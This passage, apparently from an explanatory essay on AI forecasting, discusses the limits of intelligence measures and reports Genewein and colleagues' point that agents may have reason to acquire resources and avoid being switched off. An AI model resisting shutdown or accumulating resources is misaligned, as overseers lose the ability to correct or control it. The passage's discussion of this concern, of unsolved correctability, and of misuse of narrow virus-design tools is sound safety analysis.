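None of these results includes a date or shows how likely any of the four futures is. Forecasts have to rely on other evidence, and Genewein and colleagues warn that small errors in estimated growth rates lead to very large errors over a decade.

The results also provide little evidence about whether such AI would be safe. A universal intelligence score measures how much reward an agent gets, whether for designing vaccines or pathogens. Genewein and colleagues point out that agents with very different goals may all have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Researchers have theoretical proposals for AI that accepts correction, but have not turned them into practical guarantees for the most advanced systems. Less capable AI could be dangerous too. A commenter on Armstrong's post gave the example of a narrow tool for designing viruses,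 which someone could use to cause harm even if the tool had no general intelligence.
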